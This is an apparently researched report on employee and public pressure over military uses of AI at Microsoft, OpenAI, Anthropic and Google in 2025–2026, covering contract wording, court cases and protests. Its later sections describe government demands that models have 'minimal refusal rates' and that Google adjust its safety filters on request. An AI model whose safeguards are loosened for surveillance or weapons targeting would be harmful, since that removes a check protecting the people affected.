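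European law is another plausible cause. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft feared legal and regulatory trouble because some of the data was stored in Europe. Google and Amazon had built data centres in Israel for Nimbus, partly to keep such data away from foreign regulators. The legal risk gave Microsoft's lawyers a reason to end the arrangement even if no employee had protested, though they might not have known about it without the article that revealed it.

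### Why headquarters did not know

Microsoft does not look at what its customers store, even when it is investigating them. During the second review, its staff and Covington examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. Such records can show that a customer is renting a lot of storage in the Netherlands, but not that the files are recordings of phone calls. Most customers would want this protection, and a cloud company that read their files after every newspaper allegation would lose business. But Microsoft can therefore miss serious violations unless somebody with direct knowledge comes forward.

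The people most likely to have that knowledge worked in Israel. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. People familiar with the inquiry said it examined whether staff felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the military after 7 October. After the Guardian's article, senior executives worried that some of these employees had concealed information during the first review. If they did, the "no evidence" finding of May 2025 was partly a result of the reviewers' reliance on them.

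Secrecy rules may have made this worse. Managers told engineers on the project not to mention Unit 8200 by name. The law may also have barred employees with Israeli security clearances from telling managers abroad what they had learned. Microsoft has not said this happened, but it has promised to look at how it handles clearances in some countries outside the United States.

Headquarters had some knowledge of the unit's plans, though. In November 2021 Nadella joined a meeting in Redmond with Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, who wanted to move up to 70% of the unit's data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. According to company records, Nadella suggested starting with certain workloads and working gradually towards that share. Microsoft says he attended for only ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained. The records do not show Sariel mentioning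 phone calls. Other documents suggest that Microsoft engineers expected raw intelligence, including audio files, and one intelligence source told the reporters that it was easy to work out what the data was.

The evidence is consistent with Microsoft executives knowing that they were hosting an intelligence agency's secrets and not asking what they were. Microsoft had little commercial reason to ask, because it was hoping for "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure, according to the leaked files.

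### The departure in Israel and the inquiry's results

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli sales subsidiary, would be "stepping down" at the end of the month. In its statement, Microsoft praised the subsidiary's growth and drive towards AI, according to The National (2026), and No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to hide its actions. Globes reported that Haimovich left after a team from headquarters visited Israel and questioned him. The team was investigating whether local managers had been open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, and whether other military units had also broken the terms. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department left too.

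Globes also reported that Microsoft France would run the Israeli subsidiary for the time being. Company sources denied this in Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, but IHRB repeated the claim a month later.

In June, Microsoft published its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings were the same as in September. Microsoft had invited the ministry to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The summary describes no such proof, and the suspension stayed in place.

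The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) pointed out that the summary omits the departures in Israel and cannot show what the military stored, because nobody examined the data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had joined a letter in May asking Microsoft to publish its findings. EFF complained that the public should not have to infer a connection between Haimovich's exit and the investigation.

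Microsoft also announced five changes to how it oversees such work. The table's second column is a judgment about how each might have helped with Unit 8200.

| Change | How it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Stricter human rights checks before signing national security contracts | Someone might have asked in 2021 what data the unit planned to move |
| Closer oversight of security clearances outside the United States | Local staff might have known what they could tell headquarters |
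| Periodic reviews as projects or political conditions change | Reviewers might have questioned the surge in use after October 2023 |
| More guidance for employees on acceptable uses | Engineers might have recognised the stored calls as a breach |
| A channel for reporting concerns about technology, anonymously if they wish | An engineer who knew about the audio files might have alerted headquarters |

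The reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, has been open since November 2025 and comes closest to fixing the original problem. An employee who knows about a misuse but does not trust local managers could use it. It would not help if everyone who knew supported the customer or believed that a security clearance required silence. Organisers are sceptical of internal channels in general. Shan told Alvarez that companies use them to make workers feel heard while avoiding the most important questions.

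The stricter contract checks could have a wider effect, because they apply to security customers in every country and take place before Microsoft has revenue from the deal to lose. But Microsoft has not said which findings would stop a deal, and the changes give neither employees nor outsiders a veto. Microsoft still does not inspect customers' content, so a customer could give misleading answers before signing and go undetected for years. Microsoft can also change these procedures at any time, as Google can with its AI Principles.

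### What has happened since

No Azure for Apartheid has kept protesting, and in June 2026 it demonstrated at Build for the third year running (The Arab Daily News, *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID*, 2026). The same month, a worker at a Microsoft data centre in northern Italy resigned in protest with an email to thousands of colleagues (Domani, *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft*). In August, Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft engineer who helps run the campaign, said the shutdown proved "direct action works" (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026). Microsoft told KIRO 7 that it had concluded its investigation.

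Shareholders have helped the campaign less. In December 2025 they rejected a proposal to require Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks worked. On 7 December 2026, the evening before the next annual meeting, a coalition of legal and rights groups sent the company a second warning about its Israeli contracts. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) sets out the coalition's demands, which include the full findings on Unit 8200 and an independent investigation of all contracts with the Israeli government that may contribute to violations of international law.

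A new complaint may test whether European regulators are the stronger check. Yakın Doğu Haber's *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı* reports that the Dutch data protection authority has received a complaint about an app that the Israeli army allegedly uses to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank. The complaint alleges that Microsoft's Dutch data centre helps run the app.

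Microsoft's military business in Israel may shrink whatever the regulators decide. Its contract with the defence ministry was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reported in May that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. By then, military computing units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. Employees who wanted Microsoft out of this work have gained more than the September shutdown alone gave them, but Palestinians whose calls the army records may have gained very little, because Google and Amazon are much less free to cut the army off.

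## How OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was changed after a backlash

Microsoft employees protested for well over a year before the company cut off any Israeli military unit. OpenAI moved much faster. It announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and three days later, on 2 March 2026, it announced new wording to limit surveillance of Americans. Its employees had objected, but so had customers, journalists and lawyers, and the episode began with a dispute at another company.

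### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". These limits conflicted with the "any lawful use" wording that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered for Pentagon AI contracts in January. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

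Purchased data was one of the main points of dispute. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse commercially available data on Americans, such as phone locations. Such analysis may be legal, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled it out.

On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth formally labelled Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

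Two courts have since reached opposite results, because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

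The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, executives at other companies have more reason to fear a government penalty than after the August ruling.

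Anthropic's refusal came from its management, not from a staff revolt. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the refusal was popular with Anthropic's employees, so they had little to protest. The refusal mattered more to employees at Google and OpenAI, who could now ask their own leaders to match a competitor's limits instead of giving up military work altogether.

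### OpenAI's caution about its own staff

OpenAI had worried about its employees' reaction long before this crisis. On 9 February it announced that military personnel would get ChatGPT through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. Albergotti reports that the company had spent months considering whether staff would accept this, because the Pentagon wanted to be free to put ChatGPT to "all lawful uses". OpenAI agreed to that term but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, whereas Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. Some OpenAI employees favoured the deal because they did not want to give xAI's Grok an advantage.

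A company's expectation of protest usually leaves no record, so this evidence is unusually direct. The prospect of protest seems to have delayed the deal. It may also have encouraged OpenAI to keep the guardrails, though Albergotti's sources did not make that connection. OpenAI still accepted the term that Anthropic refused later that month.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

By the evening of 26 February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They opposed using their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Unlike the Maven petitioners, they did not ask their employers to leave the business of war.

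The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter believed the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". If employees at each company knew that their counterparts also wanted to refuse, they could tell their executives that refusing would not necessarily mean losing the contract to a rival. The letter's stated aim was to create "shared understanding and solidarity", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

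The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified that every signatory worked at one of the two companies. About half remained anonymous. Verification made the anonymous signatures more credible to management without exposing people who feared for their jobs.

The letter gained signatures quickly. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total eventually reached nearly 1,000, according to TechRadar, with about eight Google employees for each one from OpenAI.

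The letter did not lead to a joint refusal. Executives could learn from it what a rival's staff wanted, but not what the rival's executives would do. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits that week, but OpenAI still made its own deal on 27 February. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, said in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) that AI companies could have "closed ranks" but had let the administration play them off against one another.

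### The agreement of 27 February and the changes of 2 March

OpenAI gave its staff only a few hours' notice of the classified agreement. That Friday afternoon, Altman told an all-hands meeting that a deal was emerging. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that he promised OpenAI would build its own "safety stack", the layers of technical and human controls around a model, and that the government would not force a model to do a task it refused. Altman also said the government was willing to put OpenAI's "red lines" in the contract, including bans on powering autonomous weapons and on domestic mass surveillance.

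The wording OpenAI published the next day was weaker than this. It let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and listed restrictions, most of which depended on existing law or Pentagon policy. The table compares that text with the changes announced on 2 March.

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of US persons | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with existing law | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of them |
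| Purchased data | No mention | The Pentagon "understands" the new limit to cover deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring with purchased personal data |
| Intelligence agencies | No exclusion, but intelligence work must comply with surveillance law | The Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA will not use the services |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
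| Other high-stakes decisions | The system may not make them where the same rules require human approval | No change |

The first version of the agreement seemed to allow constrained monitoring of US persons. The new clause prohibits any intentional domestic surveillance of them.

The largest improvement concerned purchased data. The first version protected only "private information", which would have left location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers available for analysis, according to Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI's executives had struggled to explain this gap. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, as writing that the agreement did not permit bulk analysis of such data. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse it in bulk anyway.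 But in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden said the Pentagon had bought and analysed vast amounts of Americans' data for years.

The amendment gave OpenAI something close to what Anthropic had reportedly wanted. The Pentagon may have agreed to it because the wording is less restrictive than it seems, or because it had objected mainly to Anthropic's conduct. A Pentagon official told Axios that the change proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas".

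Mulligan said the exclusion of intelligence agencies covered the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and that any of them would need a separate contract modification. Including the Defense Intelligence Agency matters because it has bought Americans' location data without a warrant. But neither of the two clauses OpenAI published mentions these agencies.

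OpenAI argues that its models could not power a fully autonomous weapon because they run only in the cloud, and such a weapon would need a model on board. This is a real obstacle, but a model in a data centre could still help choose targets. The contract offers less protection. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer, pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own weapons policies, and he did not think the published wording tied it to the current ones. OpenAI says the contract does tie the Pentagon to those policies. Bullock did think the contract held the Pentagon to existing surveillance law, so the amendment strengthened the surveillance terms, which were already stronger than the weapons terms.

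### What made OpenAI reopen the contract

After the backlash, Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the agreement. Staff, customers, journalists and lawyers had all criticised it over one weekend, so it is impossible to measure exactly how much each group contributed, though they put different kinds of pressure on the company.

Some employees publicly criticized the deal. Leo Gao, who works on keeping powerful models aligned with human intentions, accused OpenAI of "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote in a post viewed nearly 500,000 times that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Nolan reports that staff also wanted independent lawyers to review the full contract and advise concerned employees. Altman took questions about the deal in public on Saturday. On Monday 2 March, he told employees in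 an internal post, which he later shared publicly, that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Customers were leaving at the same time. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled on Saturday 28 February from the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%, according to figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). An Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). On 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

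These numbers exaggerate the size of the revolt. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's, and its daily US app users were down only 2% from the previous week. Visits to its US website fell more, by 17%. OpenAI had lost some customers and a lot of goodwill, and on Monday it could not know whether the losses would continue.

Journalists and lawyers probably had the most influence on what OpenAI changed, because they had identified purchased data as a gap in the contract and the amendment addressed it directly. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered" about ways AI could enable legal surveillance. Employees and customers made answering those questions urgent. The Decoder credits both groups but does not separate their effects.

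Staff pressure probably contributed to the amendment, but there is little reason to think it would have been enough alone. Far more employees signed the February letter at Google than at OpenAI, yet Google accepted weaker terms in April. OpenAI's employees had the advantage of objecting while customers were leaving and the Pentagon needed a replacement for Anthropic. Their request was also easy to accept, because new wording cost OpenAI no revenue and the Pentagon said it had never intended to spy on Americans.

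Altman offered his staff much less influence over how the military used the models. On 3 March he told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. He had defended this on democratic grounds over the weekend, writing that he was terrified by the idea of AI companies behaving as if they outranked the government. He added that he would also be terrified of a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

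### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Within days of the new wording, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, announced that she had resigned on principle. She accepted that AI had an important role in national security and said she had "deep respect for Sam and the team". But she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", according to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

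Kalinowski objected that OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining its guardrails, which she called "a governance concern first and foremost", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits in response to Pentagon deal*. Better wording in the agreement could not fix that, because the company had already made its decision. OpenAI replied that the agreement created "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and that it would keep discussing the issue with employees and others.

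She was a senior manager, but her departure did not start a wave of resignations like the one at Google in 2018. OpenAI's page on the agreement lists no changes to the contract after 2 March.

### How much the new wording restricts

Bullock called the amendment "a significant improvement" with respect to surveillance. Other lawyers and former officials doubted that it would prevent much surveillance, mainly because it included the word "intentionally". One former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card", because the military could collect Americans' data and then say it had not meant to.

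Laperruque (2026), a surveillance expert, explains in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that US agencies usually justify collecting Americans' data in bulk by calling it incidental to some other purpose. For example, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military obtained sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

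The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. On this reading, an analyst could ask an OpenAI model to build profiles of Americans from a purchased database, and this would not count as surveillance. The new clause offers some protection because it mentions the "use" of purchased information as well as its procurement. But OpenAI has not published a definition of surveillance, tracking or monitoring, and Laperruque considers the question unresolved. He also asks whether an excluded intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it.

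OpenAI's best answer is that it also runs its own filters on the Pentagon's requests, so it does not rely on the contract alone. Barak argued that any supplier would have to depend somewhat on the Pentagon's interpretation, and that Anthropic had expected too much from contract wording. Mulligan added that Anthropic's classified models already ran with some safeguards reduced or removed, which left its usage rules as the main protection. If OpenAI's filters work, they could block a prohibited request before lawyers had to argue about intent. But the filters also need a definition of prohibited surveillance, and the contract's ambiguous wording could make it harder for OpenAI to justify blocking a request that the Pentagon considered lawful.

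Most of the contract remains unpublished. OpenAI has said that government rules prevent it from releasing the whole contract because it covers a classified system. That is a reasonable explanation for withholding technical details, but a weaker one for withholding any clause excluding the NSA, since Altman had already announced that exclusion on social media. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral critic. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thought only publication could settle such doubts. Mulligan had first promised to explain the terms more fully, but then told one questioner that she was not obliged to share contract language.

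### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, new documents raised doubts about the safety stack. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract update that reporters obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The update listed work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an update with the same version number.

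OpenAI said it had never accepted such language. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's account of the document changed. The reporters had asked only for final contracts, and nothing they received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The Pentagon may simply have released the wrong file. When The Intercept published the story, it had not received the correct version or the full contract. The Intercept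 is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case.

If OpenAI's account is right, the company resisted a demand that would have weakened its main safeguard. Altman had assured staff that the government would not force a model to do something it refused to do. That assurance would mean much less if the model were trained to refuse almost nothing. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist, thought "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. The Pentagon could have had a more ordinary reason for wanting minimal refusal. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for airstrikes, and armed forces cannot depend on software that refuses lawful orders.

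The documents do not show what OpenAI finally agreed to supply. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but all the text under it is blacked out in the released copy.

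## Google's 2026 Pentagon agreement and the campaign inside the company

OpenAI's staff had only a few hours' notice of their company's classified agreement, so most of their protest came afterwards. Google employees who feared a similar deal had two months to try to prevent one. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, has given the fullest account of what they tried. He published it after resigning, as a long essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), and a shorter version, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

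Turner is not a neutral witness, since he wanted Google to refuse the deal and criticises several people by name for doing too little. He quotes private messages only with permission, and warns readers that they cannot check his descriptions of private conversations. Other evidence, including a petition and a court brief, supports the public parts of his campaign, but he is the only source for his account of meetings and unanswered messages.

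### One chief scientist or a hundred engineers

Turner's campaign began with immigration enforcement. In January 2026, Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed at least two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition about those contracts. He thought its executives had probably learned how to withstand sit-ins, strikes and even a mass resignation of engineers.

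He reasoned that Google would hardly care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few stars who are very hard to replace. He thought it might be enough if ten of those stars quit, or even one. He had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini project. Dean had publicly called one of the January killings "absolutely shameful". In 2018, Dean, Demis Hassabis and DeepMind had signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

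Turner thought a threat to leave would be easier to defeat if it came from several star researchers than from one. If five senior researchers told chief executive Sundar Pichai that they would leave, he would need to win over only some of them. In Turner's example, he could offer the most senior ones a $15 million bonus to stay. Once a few accepted, the others would no longer know who was still committed, and would doubt that leaving on their own could change anything.

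Such a plan is fragile, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If the plan needs all five people to hold firm, and each has an 80% chance of doing so, it has a 33% chance of surviving (0.8⁵). If bonuses reduce each person's chance to 60%, the plan's chance falls to 8%. Paying all five would cost $75 million, far less than a long delay to Gemini might. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google does pay such bonuses, though the company was trying to stop rivals from poaching its staff.

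A plan that relied on Dean alone avoided this problem, but it would fail if he declined. Turner says several senior employees, whom he does not name, signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

On 9 February Turner wrote to Dean, who suggested he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner says none of the three replied. Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner the following month.

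### The petition to Dean and the court brief

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in late February gave the campaign the new aim of stopping Google from accepting "all lawful use" of its models. On 26 February Turner urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 reacted with a heart. Turner believed Google disapproved of organising in large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and contacted them privately about a petition to Dean.

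About 250 people from DeepMind and Google's research division signed the petition within a day or two. It asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed the signers' red lines, and The New York Times reported on it. The red lines resembled Anthropic's limits and covered surveillance only of Americans. A footnote explained that many signers objected to warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but had left this out to improve their chances. Turner now regrets making that concession before any negotiation began.

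He also looked for allies outside Google. At a conference in Paris that week he approached Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Russell told the audience that the organisation he helps lead, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, would probably poll its members on whether to support Anthropic. Turner writes that the association never held the poll or issued the statement. He recalls its director giving him several reasons, including that Anthropic had by then made its own position clear.

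In March the nonprofit Protect Democracy organised the court brief in which employees of competing AI companies supported Anthropic. Turner signed it, and wrote that no laws "were designed to protect against AI analysis of surveillance data". He says he was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from DeepMind, and that he also approached Dean, who signed. Turner urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company too, arguing that if the government could threaten Anthropic this way, it could later threaten Google. Google did not file one, though Microsoft did.

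### Pentagon doubts about Google

On 18 March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after the 2018 protests. According to a former official, Google employees' signatures on the brief added to these concerns. Some people in the administration feared that Google might agree to broad military use of its AI and then pull out again.

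Turner takes some credit for this hesitation because he had recruited many of the Google signers. The newspaper's sources support the claim that the brief worried officials, but they don't establish how much. The older protest over Maven probably mattered at least as much, because without it the officials would have had less reason to think that a few signatures could lead Google to withdraw.

A protest that ended in 2018 was therefore still making Google a less attractive supplier eight years later. Employees who wanted Google to stay out of military work could count this as a success, but it could also have given Google a reason to offer the Pentagon better terms. In the agreement it signed in April, Google gave up any veto and promised to help adjust the model's safety filters. A customer would probably want such assurances from a supplier that had walked away before. Nobody has shown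 that the Pentagon asked for these clauses because of the protests. If it did, the protests made the final contract worse by the employees' own standards.

### The lunch with Dean and the proposal to Hassabis

Turner and Dean had lunch in Mountain View, California, on 17 March. Turner suggested that Dean lead a new internal body to review military deals, and says Dean did not take up the idea. Turner gives no other details of the conversation.

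Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because Turner believes such a threat would have won at least a few binding limits in the contract. This is plausible, but the contract is weak evidence for it, since Dean could have made the threat and failed if Pichai did not believe him or was more afraid of the government. In a later comment under the essay, Turner said his impression was that Dean had been against the deal "but not particularly firmly".

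On 1 April he next messaged Hassabis, who was then DeepMind's chief executive, about a 25-page proposal for contract wording and oversight that he had written on holiday. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says that their more junior colleagues liked the proposal but expected a response to take months, and that the senior staff eventually stopped answering him. He has published a generic version of the proposal, but only he has described how DeepMind handled it.

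Google's silence does not prove bad faith, since a large company might well need months to assess such a proposal. But Google was negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, so a slow review had the same result as a refusal.

Senior managers had also been telling Turner since March that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He replied with a memo predicting that they would sign one, citing the company's large share of government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases and its weakened AI Principles. If Turner's account of these assurances is accurate, they may have persuaded other employees to wait until it was too late to influence the deal.

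### The letter of 27 April

Employees made their last attempt to stop the agreement in a letter to Pichai on the day Google signed it. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) lists lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance among their concerns.

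They asked Pichai to refuse to make Google's AI available for any classified work, whereas the February petition had opposed only certain uses. The signers felt that their "proximity to this technology" made them responsible for preventing its most dangerous uses, as quoted in CBS News' *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work*. Google cannot see what happens on a network cut off from the internet, so the employees justified the broader demand by arguing that any promise about particular uses would come down to "trust us", The Next Web reported.

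This demand was too broad because it would also have ruled out classified work that few people object to, such as logistics. Turner did not think a ban on all classified contracts was the right line, but he signed because he preferred it to no line at all.

Reports disagree about how many people signed. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported more than 560 signatures, and the same outlet's article on the letter reported more than 580. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600. A week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total had reached around 1,000. The most likely explanation is that people kept signing, although the highest figure comes from a single anonymous source. Even 1,000 people would be about 0.5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, roughly a tenth of the share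 who signed the Maven petition.

The signers were unusually senior, however. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, along with senior DeepMind researchers. Some signers worked in Google Cloud, the division that sells to governments.

The letter had almost no time to influence Google, which signed the agreement within hours of Bloomberg publishing an article about the letter shortly after noon in Washington. Nolan wrote in August that employees had signed the letter after the deal, but this can be true only of those who added their names later. Google did not announce the agreement to its staff, and Turner found out at 11.45 that night from a group chat on the messaging app Signal.

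### What Google agreed to

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The table compares its publicly known terms with those of OpenAI's amended agreement.

| Subject | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, after the March changes |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful purposes", with listed restrictions |
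| Domestic surveillance | The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control | The system "shall not be intentionally used" for surveillance of US persons |
| Autonomous weapons | The system "should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control | The system may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
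| Safety filters | Google helps adjust them at the government's request | OpenAI says it runs its own |
| Military decisions | Google has no right to control or veto lawful ones | Altman told staff they have no say in them |

Google's contract says that its system "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" the two practices its employees feared most. Experts told Nolan that this wording creates no enforceable obligation for the Pentagon. Contracts normally use "shall not" to impose a duty, while "should not" expresses an expectation. The clause also seems to allow both practices with "appropriate" human oversight, and the published wording does not define "appropriate" or specify who decides.

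Unlike OpenAI's weapons clause, Google's mentions target selection and does not depend on policies that the Pentagon can rewrite. It could restrict the military more than OpenAI's if it were binding, but it is not, so Google has little to enforce.

The duty to adjust safety filters may matter more than any of this wording. A supplier that cannot see a classified network can still train its model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals carry over when the model is used there. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer, read Google's terms as obliging the company to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He had not seen similar language in OpenAI's agreement, and he said OpenAI's surveillance clause appeared to offer a contractual guarantee that Google's lacked. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the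 Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence, which is incomplete because most of OpenAI's contract is unpublished.

A military can have legitimate reasons to want adjustable filters, since those on a consumer chatbot may block questions about explosives or injuries that soldiers and medics need to ask. A narrower clause could have covered such cases by allowing changes for agreed purposes and letting Google refuse others.

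### Google's defence of the deal

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered the protesters in a memo on 28 April. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" for a long time, but he did not directly confirm the new contract, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). He also argued that engaging with governments on national security "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (Financial Times, quoted in The Verge Today, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026).

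Google publicly described itself as part of a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that support national security, the Washington Examiner reported. This gave it a defence it had lacked in 2018, when employees could treat Maven as Google's own choice. Since OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, Google could argue that refusing would not keep AI off classified networks. It could also point to the legal and business risks of refusing, which the treatment of Anthropic had made obvious.

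These are good reasons to sell to the Pentagon, but they justify the particular terms less well. OpenAI had obtained firmer wording on surveillance eight weeks earlier, when the Pentagon had fewer suppliers. Google may have asked for similar wording and failed to get it. Neither Walker's argument about democracies nor the comparison with other companies explains why Google agreed to a duty to loosen its filters.

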